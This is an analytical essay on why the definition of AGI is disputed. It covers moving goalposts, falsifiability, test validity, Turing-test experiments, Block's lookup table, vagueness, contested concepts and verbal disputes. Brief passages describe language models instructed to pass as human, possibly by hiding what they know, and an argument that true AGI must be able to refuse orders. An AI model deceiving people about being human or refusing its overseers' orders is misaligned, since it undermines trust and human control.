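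The human performance that a machine is compared with can rise too. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" has no well-defined reference point, partly because people differ in the tools they have, and AI is now one of those tools. Suppose a machine scores 70 on some task, a person working alone scores 60, and a person using the machine scores 75. A year later the machine scores 85 and a person using it scores 88. The machine is now far ahead of the person working alone but still behind the person using it. Because a person can also hand in the machine's answer, no machine could outperform a user who always knew when to trust it.

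Real users do not always know when to trust a machine. *The AGI Paradox*, an online essay, cites research on consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4. They completed 12 percent more work, 25 percent faster and at 40 percent higher quality, on tasks that suited the model, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on tasks that did not. People who misjudge a machine like this might also overrule it when it is right, so the machine could outperform them.

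A definition can keep this point of comparison fixed by stating which tools people may use, but most definitions do not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites the definition used in expert surveys, which requires "unaided machines" to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That wording rules out human help for the machines but leaves open whether machines may help the workers.

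### Unfalsifiable claims and the "no true Scotsman" move

In an essay of 1950–51, the philosopher Antony Flew described how people can revise a claim until nothing is left of it. *A response to Flew on religion and falsifiability* (Steane, 2026) reprints the essay and answers it. In Flew's parable, two explorers find a jungle clearing with flowers and weeds, and one says a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but no gardener appears. The believer says that the gardener is invisible, then that he has no scent, makes no sound and does not feel electric shocks. The skeptic finally asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications" and concluded that a claim has no content if it rules nothing out.

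Hofstadter's prediction about chess ruled out something machines might do, so Deep Blue could refute it. Someone who says that no machine is intelligent, but stops counting each ability as a sign of intelligence once machines acquire it, rules out nothing that machines might do. They could say the same thing whether the best machine was a pocket calculator or could do everything except run companies, so a listener can't learn from it what machines can do.

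Some statements that no evidence could refute are harmless. "No bachelor is married" is true by definition, and nobody mistakes it for a discovery about bachelors. Problems arise when people treat a definition as a finding, as in a well-known example from Flew. A man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he hears of a Scotsman who does, he says that no *true* Scotsman would. He has replaced a claim about what Scotsmen eat with a definition of a Scotsman, without admitting that the claim was wrong.

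Someone could do the same with jokes. They claim that no machine can write a funny joke, then learn that raters preferred ChatGPT's short jokes to those of ordinary people. They reply that no machine can write a *truly* funny one. If "truly funny" just means that a person wrote it, this is the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. If it means staying funny for a whole story, the claim is new and a test could refute it, but they should still admit that the old one failed.

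People who announce AGI can make the opposite mistake by fitting the definition to whatever machine exists. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, an opinion column from September 2026, accuses technology companies of expanding the definition to fit "whatever shipped on Sunday". In March, a podcast host asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company would count as AGI, and Huang replied that AGI had been achieved. In September he announced its arrival again, with GPT-6 Astra. He may have kept the same definition, since AGI that existed in March would still exist in September. But if someone always sets the threshold at the level of the best existing machine, AGI is achieved by definition, and announcing it is as uninformative as denying it by a standard no machine could meet.

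### Critics who keep the concept and change the evidence

Few critics hold the rule attributed to them in this argument. Most can reply that they have always meant the same thing by intelligence and have only learned that certain performances are poor evidence of it. A doctor who learns that a second illness causes the same rash as measles stops treating the rash as proof of measles, but her definition of measles stays the same. Someone who stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue may have made the same kind of correction, rather than rejecting chess just because a machine could play it.

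*No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, shows that a critic can hold a demand fixed. Shane Legg had said that some people now set the bar for AGI so high that most humans would not pass. Marcus replied that Legg was lowering it, like a basketball rim dropped from 10 feet to 7. People are bad at arithmetic with long numbers, but Marcus would not buy a calculator that was merely better than the best human, and he expects AGI to get such sums right as well. He requires this of AGI even though calculators have done it for decades, so he does not drop abilities from his standard because machines have them. Even if no human meets that standard, it is still fixed.

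A commenter on Marcus's blog who works for an assessment organization applies the same reply to exams. The commenter wrote that rejecting human exams as tests of AI is "not us moving the goalposts", because what matters about a score is what people can infer from it. This is only a blog comment, but it agrees with Mitchell's objection to such exams.

The weakness of this defense is that a critic who finds a new flaw in the evidence after every success, and never says what would be enough, gives the same verdicts as someone who holds the rule. We cannot tell them apart by their past verdicts. Flew ended his essay with a question that could distinguish them: what would have to happen for you to accept that you were wrong? Steane, a physicist and a Christian, answers by listing things that, if they were otherwise, would make him give up his religious commitment. A critic who names an achievement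 in advance, and agrees that AGI has arrived when a machine manages it, escapes the charge in the same way. People who say that AGI has arrived should also be able to say what would show that it has not.

Some arguments that AGI will not be achieved do not depend on a rising threshold. *The AGI Paradox* criticizes shifting definitions, but its conclusion rests on a fixed requirement, autonomy. Following the physicist David Deutsch, it holds that a general intelligence must choose its own motives and be able to refuse orders. It argues that autonomous AGI will not emerge, "not because we can't build it, but because we won't", since companies want products they can control. A company that ignored the commercial risk might therefore meet the requirement.

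The argument from a rising threshold works against anyone who stops counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, or who always sets the threshold above the best existing machine. No machine could change such a person's mind, so their denial that AGI has arrived is not evidence about any machine. The argument does not work against Marcus, or against Searle, whose demand for consciousness may be impossible to check but does not rise as machines improve. Nor does it show that AGI has arrived, because a person can give a bad reason for a correct answer. Rzeszucinski may be right that people will never agree, but a machine could have general intelligence even if they disagree.

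## When it is fair to change the test

A critic who drops a test after a machine passes it may be evading the result or correcting a mistake. To tell which, we need to know why anyone took the test as evidence of intelligence.

### How a score supports a conclusion

Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in a 1955 paper. A score supports a conclusion about an unobserved property only if a theory links the score to that property. A test can measure the wrong thing consistently, so *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) treats reliability, the consistency of results, as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

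A vocabulary test might use 50 words drawn at random from a dictionary of 20,000. A woman who knows 40 of them probably knows about 16,000 of the dictionary's words. This inference assumes that the 50 words are typical of the rest. If she had memorized the list beforehand, she would score 50, and the same calculation would give an estimate of all 20,000.

Concluding that a person is intelligent from her score on a vocabulary test requires a further theory, for instance that among people who have read about the same amount, those who reason well pick up more words. That theory may be true of people but fail for a language model, which has read far more than any person. The test could then measure the model's vocabulary correctly but be weak evidence of how well it reasons.

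### Why one exam says more about a person

Charles Spearman proposed the general factor, or g, in 1904. Louis Thurstone argued in 1938 for seven separate abilities instead, such as verbal fluency and perceptual speed. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reports that later psychologists reconciled the two by placing specific abilities below a general one in a hierarchy. Intelligence tests predict academic success, job performance, health and how long people live.

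Human abilities correlate, so a person's score on one test helps predict their scores on others. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.6 among adults. Someone who scores two standard deviations above the mean on the first test, better than about 98 percent of people, will on average score 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on the second, better than about 88 percent. If the correlation were zero, the best guess for the second score would be the mean, whatever the first score was.

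The figure of 0.6 describes adults and may not hold for machines. Deep Blue's skill at chess was no evidence that it could hold a conversation. Kanaya and Magine (2024), in *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations*, add that human intelligence tests are normed on a human population and that machines make different mistakes from people. For example, language models of the time could give very different answers to two wordings of a request that mean the same to a person.

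Machine abilities may still correlate. Gignac and Szodorai describe AGI as the shared variance in the performance of artificial systems, or how far systems that do well at some tasks also do well at others. Researchers can measure this by giving many systems many tests. A strong correlation would make a single score more informative about similar systems, but it would not show how able any of them was.

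### Training for the test

Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence, in both people and machines, as the greatest capacity to complete tasks that are new to the test taker. Ideally, the test taker does not know what type of question to expect. If they have practiced on similar questions, a high score shows achievement or expertise instead. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown more achievement or expertise than intelligence. Marcus pointed out in 2023 that the answers to a test may be in an AI system's training data, and that outsiders often cannot check because companies do not disclose that data.

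A test can also lose its value without any leak, once people start aiming at it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. If examiners favor rare words on a vocabulary test, teachers will drill rare words, and scores will rise faster than vocabularies. AI companies compete on published tests, so their systems' scores can also rise faster than their abilities, without anyone cheating.

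Neither problem proves that a high scorer lacks the ability. A student who worked through old exams may have learned the subject along the way. Fresh questions would help show whether a high scorer has the ability, and they would be fair to both the student and a machine.

### The Turing test

Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it in that form. He reasoned that if the meaning of "think" depended on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he found absurd. He later called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

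Turing based his replacement on a party game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from another room, and an interrogator tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Typing hid the players' appearance and voices, and the questions could cover almost any subject, from sonnets to chess. In one sample exchange, the respondent takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low.

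Turing saw that a machine might fail his test because it thought very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine passed. Passing could therefore count for a machine more than failing would count against it.

Jones and Bergen ran the three-party version with current models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They later published the work with an added experiment as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. They analyzed 1,023 games.

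Some models received only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
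|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that nobody can tell from a person should win about half its games, but it would also win about half if the interrogators were just guessing. To check for this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators picked the person over ELIZA 77 percent of the time, so they were not just guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half of its games in both groups, which means interrogators found it more convincing than the real people.

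Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He never set a pass mark of 50 percent, and *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 percent figure was a forecast, not his criterion. If people used the forecast as a pass mark, a machine would need to win only 30 percent of its games, and GPT-4.5 and Llama would pass overall even without the persona, though not among the undergraduates.

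To check whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59 percent with the same persona. Llama won 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass, in Finnish, though only 36 people completed the experiment. Machines did less well in speech, where human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified about 73 percent of dialogues correctly. Turing deliberately excluded voices from his test, so this does not overturn the result for typed conversation.

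It is less clear what the test measured. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of language. One of the more accurate reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness did not know something, so a model may have to hide what it knows to pass. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness."

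The table supports him. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although only GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 percent when the researchers gave it a page of instructions about slang, which did not make it twice as intelligent. Jones and Bergen reply that a model cannot win by simple tricks alone, because it must seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. Winning is therefore good evidence of conversational skill, but weaker evidence of the reasoning Turing had in mind when he imagined questions about chess and arithmetic.

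### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that the Turing test relied too much on its judges. They might reject an intelligent machine because it sounded like a machine, or accept a mindless one because they were gullible. His example of a mindless machine was ELIZA, a program that looks for key words. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody," it picks out "father" and may ask what else comes to mind about their father.

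Block then set the judges aside. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that people could define a "sensible" reply without circularity, and he asked whether a machine that always replied sensibly would have to be intelligent. His counterexample, which Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)* lists under its later nickname, goes as follows:

1. Only a limited number of characters fit into an hour of typing, so there are finitely many possible one-hour conversations.
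2. In principle, people could go through them all and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. A machine could store these conversations. After each message from the judge, it would find one that began in exactly the same way and print the next reply.
4. The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, so it would pass.
5. The machine only looks up replies, so it is not intelligent.
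6. Therefore, a machine can pass without being intelligent.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27³⁰⁰ possible messages of that length, or about 10⁴²⁹. The table would need a reply to each one just to cover opening messages, which is far more replies than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

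In a passage quoted on Podchaser's *The mind as computer 1*, Block answered that his argument "requires only that the machine be logically possible". He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. Under that definition, anything with the capacity would be intelligent, including things that could never exist. One imaginary exception is therefore enough to refute it, provided that the exception's description contains no contradiction.

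Some critics reject the fifth premise as Block uses it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, a table made for a one-hour conversation contains no replies for the 61st minute. Block could imagine a longer table, but any finite table eventually runs out.

Block's argument is a strong objection to defining intelligence by behavior, but a weak one to using behavior as evidence of intelligence. No real machine can contain the table, so a real machine that converses well must work in some other way, which might involve intelligence. Anyone who infers general intelligence from what machines do, as in a 2026 Nature article, can therefore accept Block's conclusion and keep the inference, but must still show that the observed behavior is hard to produce without intelligence.

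### Four questions about a revision

If a test counts as evidence only because of a theory, people may drop the test when they have reason to think the theory false. The bare fact that a machine passed is not such a reason, since an intelligent machine would pass too. Four questions help to separate a correction from an evasion:

- **Could someone have stated the flaw before a machine passed?** A flaw that people described in advance cannot be an excuse invented for the occasion. If nobody did, the objection may still be right, but it needs better support.
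- **Does anything besides the pass show that the indicator fails?** Examples are leaked questions, or a high score from a system that fails at closely related tasks.
- **Would the critic accept the new test's verdict on people?** If most people would fail it and the critic still calls them intelligent, the new test is not a test of intelligence either.
- **Does the critic say what would be enough?** This is Flew's question about what would have to happen for someone to admit being wrong.

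Bergen's reinterpretation of the Turing test does well on these questions. Block described the trouble with human judges 44 years before the GPT-4.5 result. The effect of the persona, and GPT-4o's tie with ELIZA, are evidence that humanlikeness and intelligence are different things. Replacing the test with new, standardized tasks, as Gignac and Szodorai propose, would treat people and machines alike. The revision is weakest on the last question, because Gignac and Szodorai specify the kind of task but not the score that would be enough. Someone who only demotes the Turing test has made a fair criticism but has not yet said what would change their mind.

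Suppose a critic accepted the five-minute test until 2025, then announced that a machine must fool every interrogator. The critic had never objected to the pass mark and offers no evidence that winning half the games is too easy. Real people would fail the new version badly, since interrogators picked the real person as the human only 77 percent of the time even against ELIZA. The critic does say what would be enough, but that alone does not make the revision fair. A critic who asked for 15 minutes would have a much better case, because people had long worried that five was too short and human witnesses could meet the same standard.

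### Lowered bars

The same questions apply to people who make a test easier. When Legg complained in 2023 about standards that most humans would fail to meet, he was defending his own definition of AGI as doing better than a typical person at virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus accused him of moving the goalposts himself. Marcus recounts in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that Legg and Goertzel had earlier approved his definition of AGI as a flexible, general intelligence at least about as resourceful and reliable as that of humans.

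That wording does not say which humans, so Legg could claim that he filled a gap by specifying typical ones. Marcus has a better case on reliability, because Legg's shorter formula does not obviously exclude a system that beats the typical person on average but makes absurd mistakes no person would make. Marcus also points out that some of the tests he proposed were beyond ordinary people from the start, and that observers at the time thought his tests were reasonable.

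Legg's complaint applies to part of what Marcus asks for. One of Marcus's proposed tests is to turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that software can verify. He would hardly deny that people who cannot do this are intelligent. The demand makes sense for a machine that people want to rely on, but failing it would not show that the machine falls short of human intelligence. His other tests, such as explaining a film's plot and the characters' motives after watching it, or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, are better for comparing a machine with human intelligence.

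Marcus's criticism of financial definitions is harder to answer. In February 2023 OpenAI described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". According to reports he cites, OpenAI and Microsoft later considered $100 billion in profits as the standard. He replied that by this standard the iPhone achieved AGI long ago. Nobody had discovered that profit was a better indicator of intelligence, so the profit standard fails as a revised test.

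The psychologist Steven Pinker questioned whether there should be a bar at all. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published an exchange with him about whether larger models would stop making the mistakes that Marcus and Ernest Davis had found in GPT-3, and whether such critics were moving the goalposts. Pinker answered that the mistakes were meant to test the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, not to serve as a benchmark, and that scientists normally devise sharper tests as they learn more. He also cited evidence that did not depend on any particular mistake. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, which he equated with about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years.

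This is a good defense of new tests for that hypothesis, because a model could stop making every known mistake and still have learned language in a very unhuman way. The defense does not help decide whether a model is AGI, because an artificial system may do what people do by other means, as Pinker said of airplanes. Pinker offered no sufficient test for AGI. He thought the concept of general intelligence meaningless, since a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. He also admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do.

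## Vague, contested or verbal: what kind of disagreement this is

If Pinker is right that general intelligence is a meaningless concept, it is unclear what people disagree about when they argue over AGI. The term "AGI" may be vague, like "tall", or contested, like "democracy", because people value different things. Or the dispute may be verbal, with two people agreeing about a machine but using one word in two ways. Whether anyone can answer "Has AGI arrived?" depends on which diagnosis is correct.

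### A thousand slightly better systems

Suppose engineers build a thousand numbered systems. System 1 is a pocket calculator that can do one of a thousand tasks. Each later system can do everything the one before it can, plus one more task, so System 1,000 can do all thousand.

1. System 1 is not AGI.
2. If a system is not AGI, the next one, which can do only one more task, is not AGI either.
3. Therefore, System 1,000 is not AGI.

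Both premises look right, and applying the second 999 times leads to the conclusion. But the same reasoning works backward. If System 1,000 is AGI and losing one task never makes a difference, the calculator is AGI too. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, because adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. It differs from the AI effect because nobody raises the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* reports that scholars usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, in the 4th century BC, and that the Sceptics later used it against the Stoics' claims to knowledge.

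In his 1994 book *Vagueness*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects the second premise. He thinks any such series has a sharp line somewhere, although nobody can know where. Suppose the way people use the word "AGI" happens to put the line at System 683. Someone who guessed 683 would be right, but the guess would not be knowledge, because it could so easily have been wrong. If people had used the word very slightly differently, the line would have been at 684 and the same person would still have guessed 683.

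Many philosophers doubt that such loose usage could fix an exact line. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, truth and logic*, developed an alternative called supervaluationism. On this view, ordinary use of a vague word permits several exact definitions, which are called admissible. A statement is definitely true if it is true under all of them, definitely false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. For example, suppose AGI has three admissible definitions, which require a system to do 600, 750 and 900 of the thousand tasks.

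| System | At least 600 tasks | At least 750 tasks | At least 900 tasks | "This system is AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | No | No | No | Definitely false |
| 800 | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| 950 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitely true |

This blocks the paradox, because the second premise is false under every definition. Under the 600-task definition, for instance, it fails between Systems 599 and 600. But the solution has the odd result that "Some system in the series is the first AGI" is definitely true, since there is a first under every definition, even though no particular system is definitely the first.

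For System 800, Williamson would say that the question has an answer nobody can know, while Fine would say it has no answer until people define the word more precisely. Either way, further tests would not help, because everyone already knows what System 800 can do. Both views still allow clear cases at the two ends, so vagueness alone does not make "Has AGI arrived?" unanswerable.

The number of clear cases depends on which definitions are admissible. If someone added a fourth definition that required all thousand tasks, System 950 would no longer definitely be AGI. If another required consciousness, perhaps nobody could ever establish that a system was definitely AGI. Supervaluationism has no rule for choosing the admissible definitions, and people disagree about which definitions of AGI to admit.

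### Clear from afar, disputed on approach

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with driving to the Bay Area, a vague destination that is clear from far away but disputed up close. A driver leaving Denver doesn't need to know the Bay Area's borders, because it is far to the west under every definition. At Vacaville, more than 50 miles short of San Francisco, a passenger who counts every county on the bay and another who means only the city would agree about where the car is but disagree about whether they had arrived.

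In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When every existing system was narrow, people could use the term loosely and still be understood. She wrote in 2026 that the best systems had now passed some people's definitions of AGI but fell well short of others'.

Irving's comparison makes AGI sound a little easier than it is, because a car that keeps going will soon satisfy all its passengers. Toner says that if machines had progressed smoothly, say, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But real systems are uneven. One might outperform most adults at most computer tasks, yet learn a new skill much more slowly than a person. It would meet a definition based on performance but might get no closer to one based on learning, however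 much its performance improved. People could therefore disagree for many years about whether AGI has arrived.

### Gallie's contested concepts

Many people insist that their own definition of "AGI" is the right one. If the term were only vague, they might be content to split the difference, as they would over whether a man of average height is tall. Gallie (1956) tried to explain disputes of this kind in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. He noted that people who argue about whether a picture is painted in oils agree on what that means, but those who argue about whether it is a work of art may not agree on what "work of art" means. He thought that such a dispute could be genuine and "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" even though no argument could end it.

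Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to win over everyone else. They know which team currently has the most supporters, but this does not settle which team plays best.

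He gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The word credits someone or something with an achievement that people value.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. The achievement is open, which means that it can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and understands something of their criteria.
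6. All sides take their idea from an original example whose authority they accept.
7. Their rivalry plausibly sustains or develops that original achievement as well as possible.

"Intelligence" meets the condition about value, since calling someone intelligent is usually praise. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call it a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". They argue that any definition of AGI therefore includes a judgment about which abilities matter. OpenAI's charter ranks economically valuable work above other work, and a definition that leaves out physical tasks ranks mental skills above manual ones. A critic could object that a person can recognize intelligence in a machine they wish nobody had built, but that person is still crediting the machine with something, much as one can admire an opponent's skill.

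The next four conditions also fit well. Intelligence includes learning, reasoning and planning, and people rank these differently. Calculators changed how much credit people give for arithmetic, which few would have predicted in 1900. Legg and Marcus each know the other's standard and argue against it.

It is more doubtful that intelligence meets Gallie's condition of an original example whose authority all sides accept. The obvious candidate is the human mind, since most definitions compare machines with people. But Goertzel calls the human level arbitrary, so at least one prominent participant does not accept that example. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also finds that intelligence has several of Gallie's properties, and leaves open whether there is a shared example. It concludes only that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the dispute.

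It is also uncertain whether the rivalry between definitions does any good. People who define intelligence as learning have designed tests that people who define it by performance might not have designed, which is the kind of benefit Gallie had in mind. But he warned that such rivalry could do more harm than good, for example by leading to savage political divisions.

Gallie needed the last two conditions to tell a contested concept from a merely confused one. If one team only wants to bowl fast and another only wants to bowl straight, they are not competing, and they are mistaken to quarrel over who the champions are. The same could be true of AGI. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results. A scientist who wants to recreate the mind and an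 engineer who wants a capable tool could each succeed whether or not the other did, so they would disagree only about what to call AGI.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell whether a disagreement is verbal. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and his friends argue about whether he goes around the squirrel. He passes to its north, east, south and west, but never behind it. Once the friends separate these two meanings of "go around", their disagreement ends.

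Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His test has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a claim in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, settling the claim either way should make reasonable parties agree on the original question.
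3. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about the world. If they cannot, it is probably verbal.

He allows an exception for words so basic that banning them leaves no way to state the disagreement. "Good" may be one of them, if a language has no other moral terms. "AGI" is unlikely to be another, since people can list what a system does without using the term.

Suppose Ana says that a system is AGI and Ben says it is not, although they agree on every test result. They then stop using the terms "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level". They still agree that the system does better than a typical adult at 800 of a thousand tasks and fails at 50 tasks that nearly every adult finds easy. They can also use what Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, which gives each meaning its own name. If AGI₁ means doing better than a typical adult at most of the tasks, and AGI₂ means doing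 so at all of them, both accept that the system is AGI₁ but not AGI₂. If they can think of nothing else to disagree about, their dispute was verbal.

People who agree on a system's test results may still disagree about more than the meaning of "AGI". Ana might expect the system to do equally well on a thousand new tasks, while Ben suspects that the old ones were in its training data. Testing the system on new tasks could show who is right. Before calling a dispute about AGI verbal, people should therefore ask both sides what they expect the system to do next.

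Chloe and Dev disagree about whether a system can learn on the job. Once the word "AGI" is banned, Chloe claims that after six months of processing invoices, the system would make fewer mistakes than at the start, without retraining by its developers, and Dev denies it. An office could test this by comparing the system's mistakes on 200 invoices in the first week with its mistakes on 200 equally difficult ones in the last. If both of them think AGI requires this ability and accept that the system has everything else AGI needs, the trial would also settle their original dispute about whether the system is AGI.

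Their dispute could still be partly verbal. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a system built like OpenAI's o3 could not acquire new skills from experience unless someone updated its training. But such a system might keep notes on its mistakes and consult them later. Chloe may count this as learning, while Dev counts only changes to the model itself. They should then ban the word "learn" as well. If both expect the notes to reduce mistakes, they disagree only about the word. If Dev expects the notes not to help, they should run the trial.

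Chalmers also stresses that the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another, so nobody can dismiss the whole argument about AGI as "just semantics". Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Calling a dispute merely verbal is therefore a serious charge, and *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who makes it against philosophers who choose their words carefully.

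The method also shows that it matters little whether Williamson is right about vagueness. Chalmers imagines two people who accept Williamson's theory and agree on a man's exact height, but dispute whether he is tall. If there is a sharp line, one of them is right, but Chalmers still counts their dispute as verbal in a broad sense because it is just as pointless as the one about the squirrel. Ana and Ben would likewise learn nothing new about the machine from a hidden fact about where "AGI" begins.

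Some verbal disputes still matter. Whether a killing counts as "murder" can affect how long someone spends in prison, and calling an act "torture" changes how people respond to it. If "AGI" appears in a contract, someone will have to decide what it covers. The term also carries prestige, so Ana and Ben may go on arguing about which of their two meanings deserves the name. They would then disagree about which abilities matter most, as the supporters in Gallie's example do about bowling. Test results cannot settle that disagreement, but they can help people see what each choice would involve.

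### Replacing a loose concept with an exact one

If "AGI" has no single exact meaning to discover, people can still choose one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication, the deliberate replacement of a loose concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place, as well as exact, fruitful and as simple as the other aims allow. Carnap's best-known example is "fish", which in an older everyday sense included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because the animals it covers have more in common and so zoologists can say more about them.

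*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* takes the same approach to AGI. It stipulates a definition, chosen because people can assess it and because it affects how they design systems. The definition isn't meant to capture what "intelligence" has always meant, since the word came from ordinary language and never had a settled meaning there.

The best replacement depends on the purpose. A labor ministry might ask whether a system can do most office jobs at least as well as the median worker and more cheaply. A psychologist might ask whether it learns unfamiliar tasks with no more practice than an adult needs. Either question could have a definite answer once someone specified the jobs or tasks, and the answers could differ without contradiction. The $100 billion profit standard is exact, but it fails Carnap's requirement that a replacement be similar to the original concept.

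P. F. Strawson objected that Carnap's method changes the subject, because explaining a different concept doesn't help someone who is puzzled by an ordinary one. A person who wants to know whether a machine has a mind like theirs may feel that both the ministry's question and the psychologist's change the subject in this way. The objection has less force for many other purposes. An employer or a regulator usually wants to know what a system can do, and would lose little by replacing "AGI" with a more exact question.

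An explication still involves a value judgment, because someone has to choose its purpose, and that choice may favor some people's interests over others'. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore proposes auditing who sets, certifies and can revise a definition.

### Whether to drop the term

If exact questions can replace "AGI", people may be better off without the word. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues against making AGI the field's main goal. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Such talk creates an illusion of consensus, because researchers who use the same word seem to share a goal when they do not. It supports bad science, since nobody can refute a claim that does not specify its subject. It makes political and ethical choices look purely technical. It lets money, fashion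 or luck determine which goals researchers pursue. It allows researchers to put off deciding what kind of generality they want. And it shuts out communities and disciplines that should have a say.

Researchers may mean different things by "generality". One list gives eight, including how many tasks a system does, whether it can learn any task, how many kinds of data it handles and whether it copes with data it has not seen before. A system could be general in one of these respects and narrow in another.

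Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that the field should keep AGI as its goal and define it better. They admit they cannot rule this out, but answer that people like AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, while they would prefer researchers to pursue many specific goals. They add that even a careful definition would not remove the hype attached to the words "general" and "intelligence". This is a serious problem for explication, because readers may ignore the definition and respond to the name. However, the paper argues against AGI as a research goal, and someone could accept that whole argument and still reasonably ask whether a machine meets a particular definition.

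Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reaching AGI would not be a milestone at all. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, which could not have been in doubt about whether its bomb had exploded, and whose success had immediate effects. They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fatal flaw in each:

- Definitions based on impact describe the world as much as the system. Whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients.
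- Definitions based on a system's internal workings are hard to apply, because researchers cannot easily observe those workings and a system may pass behavioral tests without them.
- Definitions based on test scores run into Goodhart's law, since companies can build systems that beat the tests without being useful.

They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should not change what businesses or governments do. This follows more easily for someone who, like them, cares mainly about AI's impact. They set aside definitions based on internal workings because those workings don't interest them for their own sake, but they might interest a philosopher or psychologist. An announcement could also have legal consequences if a contract depended on it. Even so, their argument gives most people good reason to ask what a system will change rather than whether it counts as AGI.

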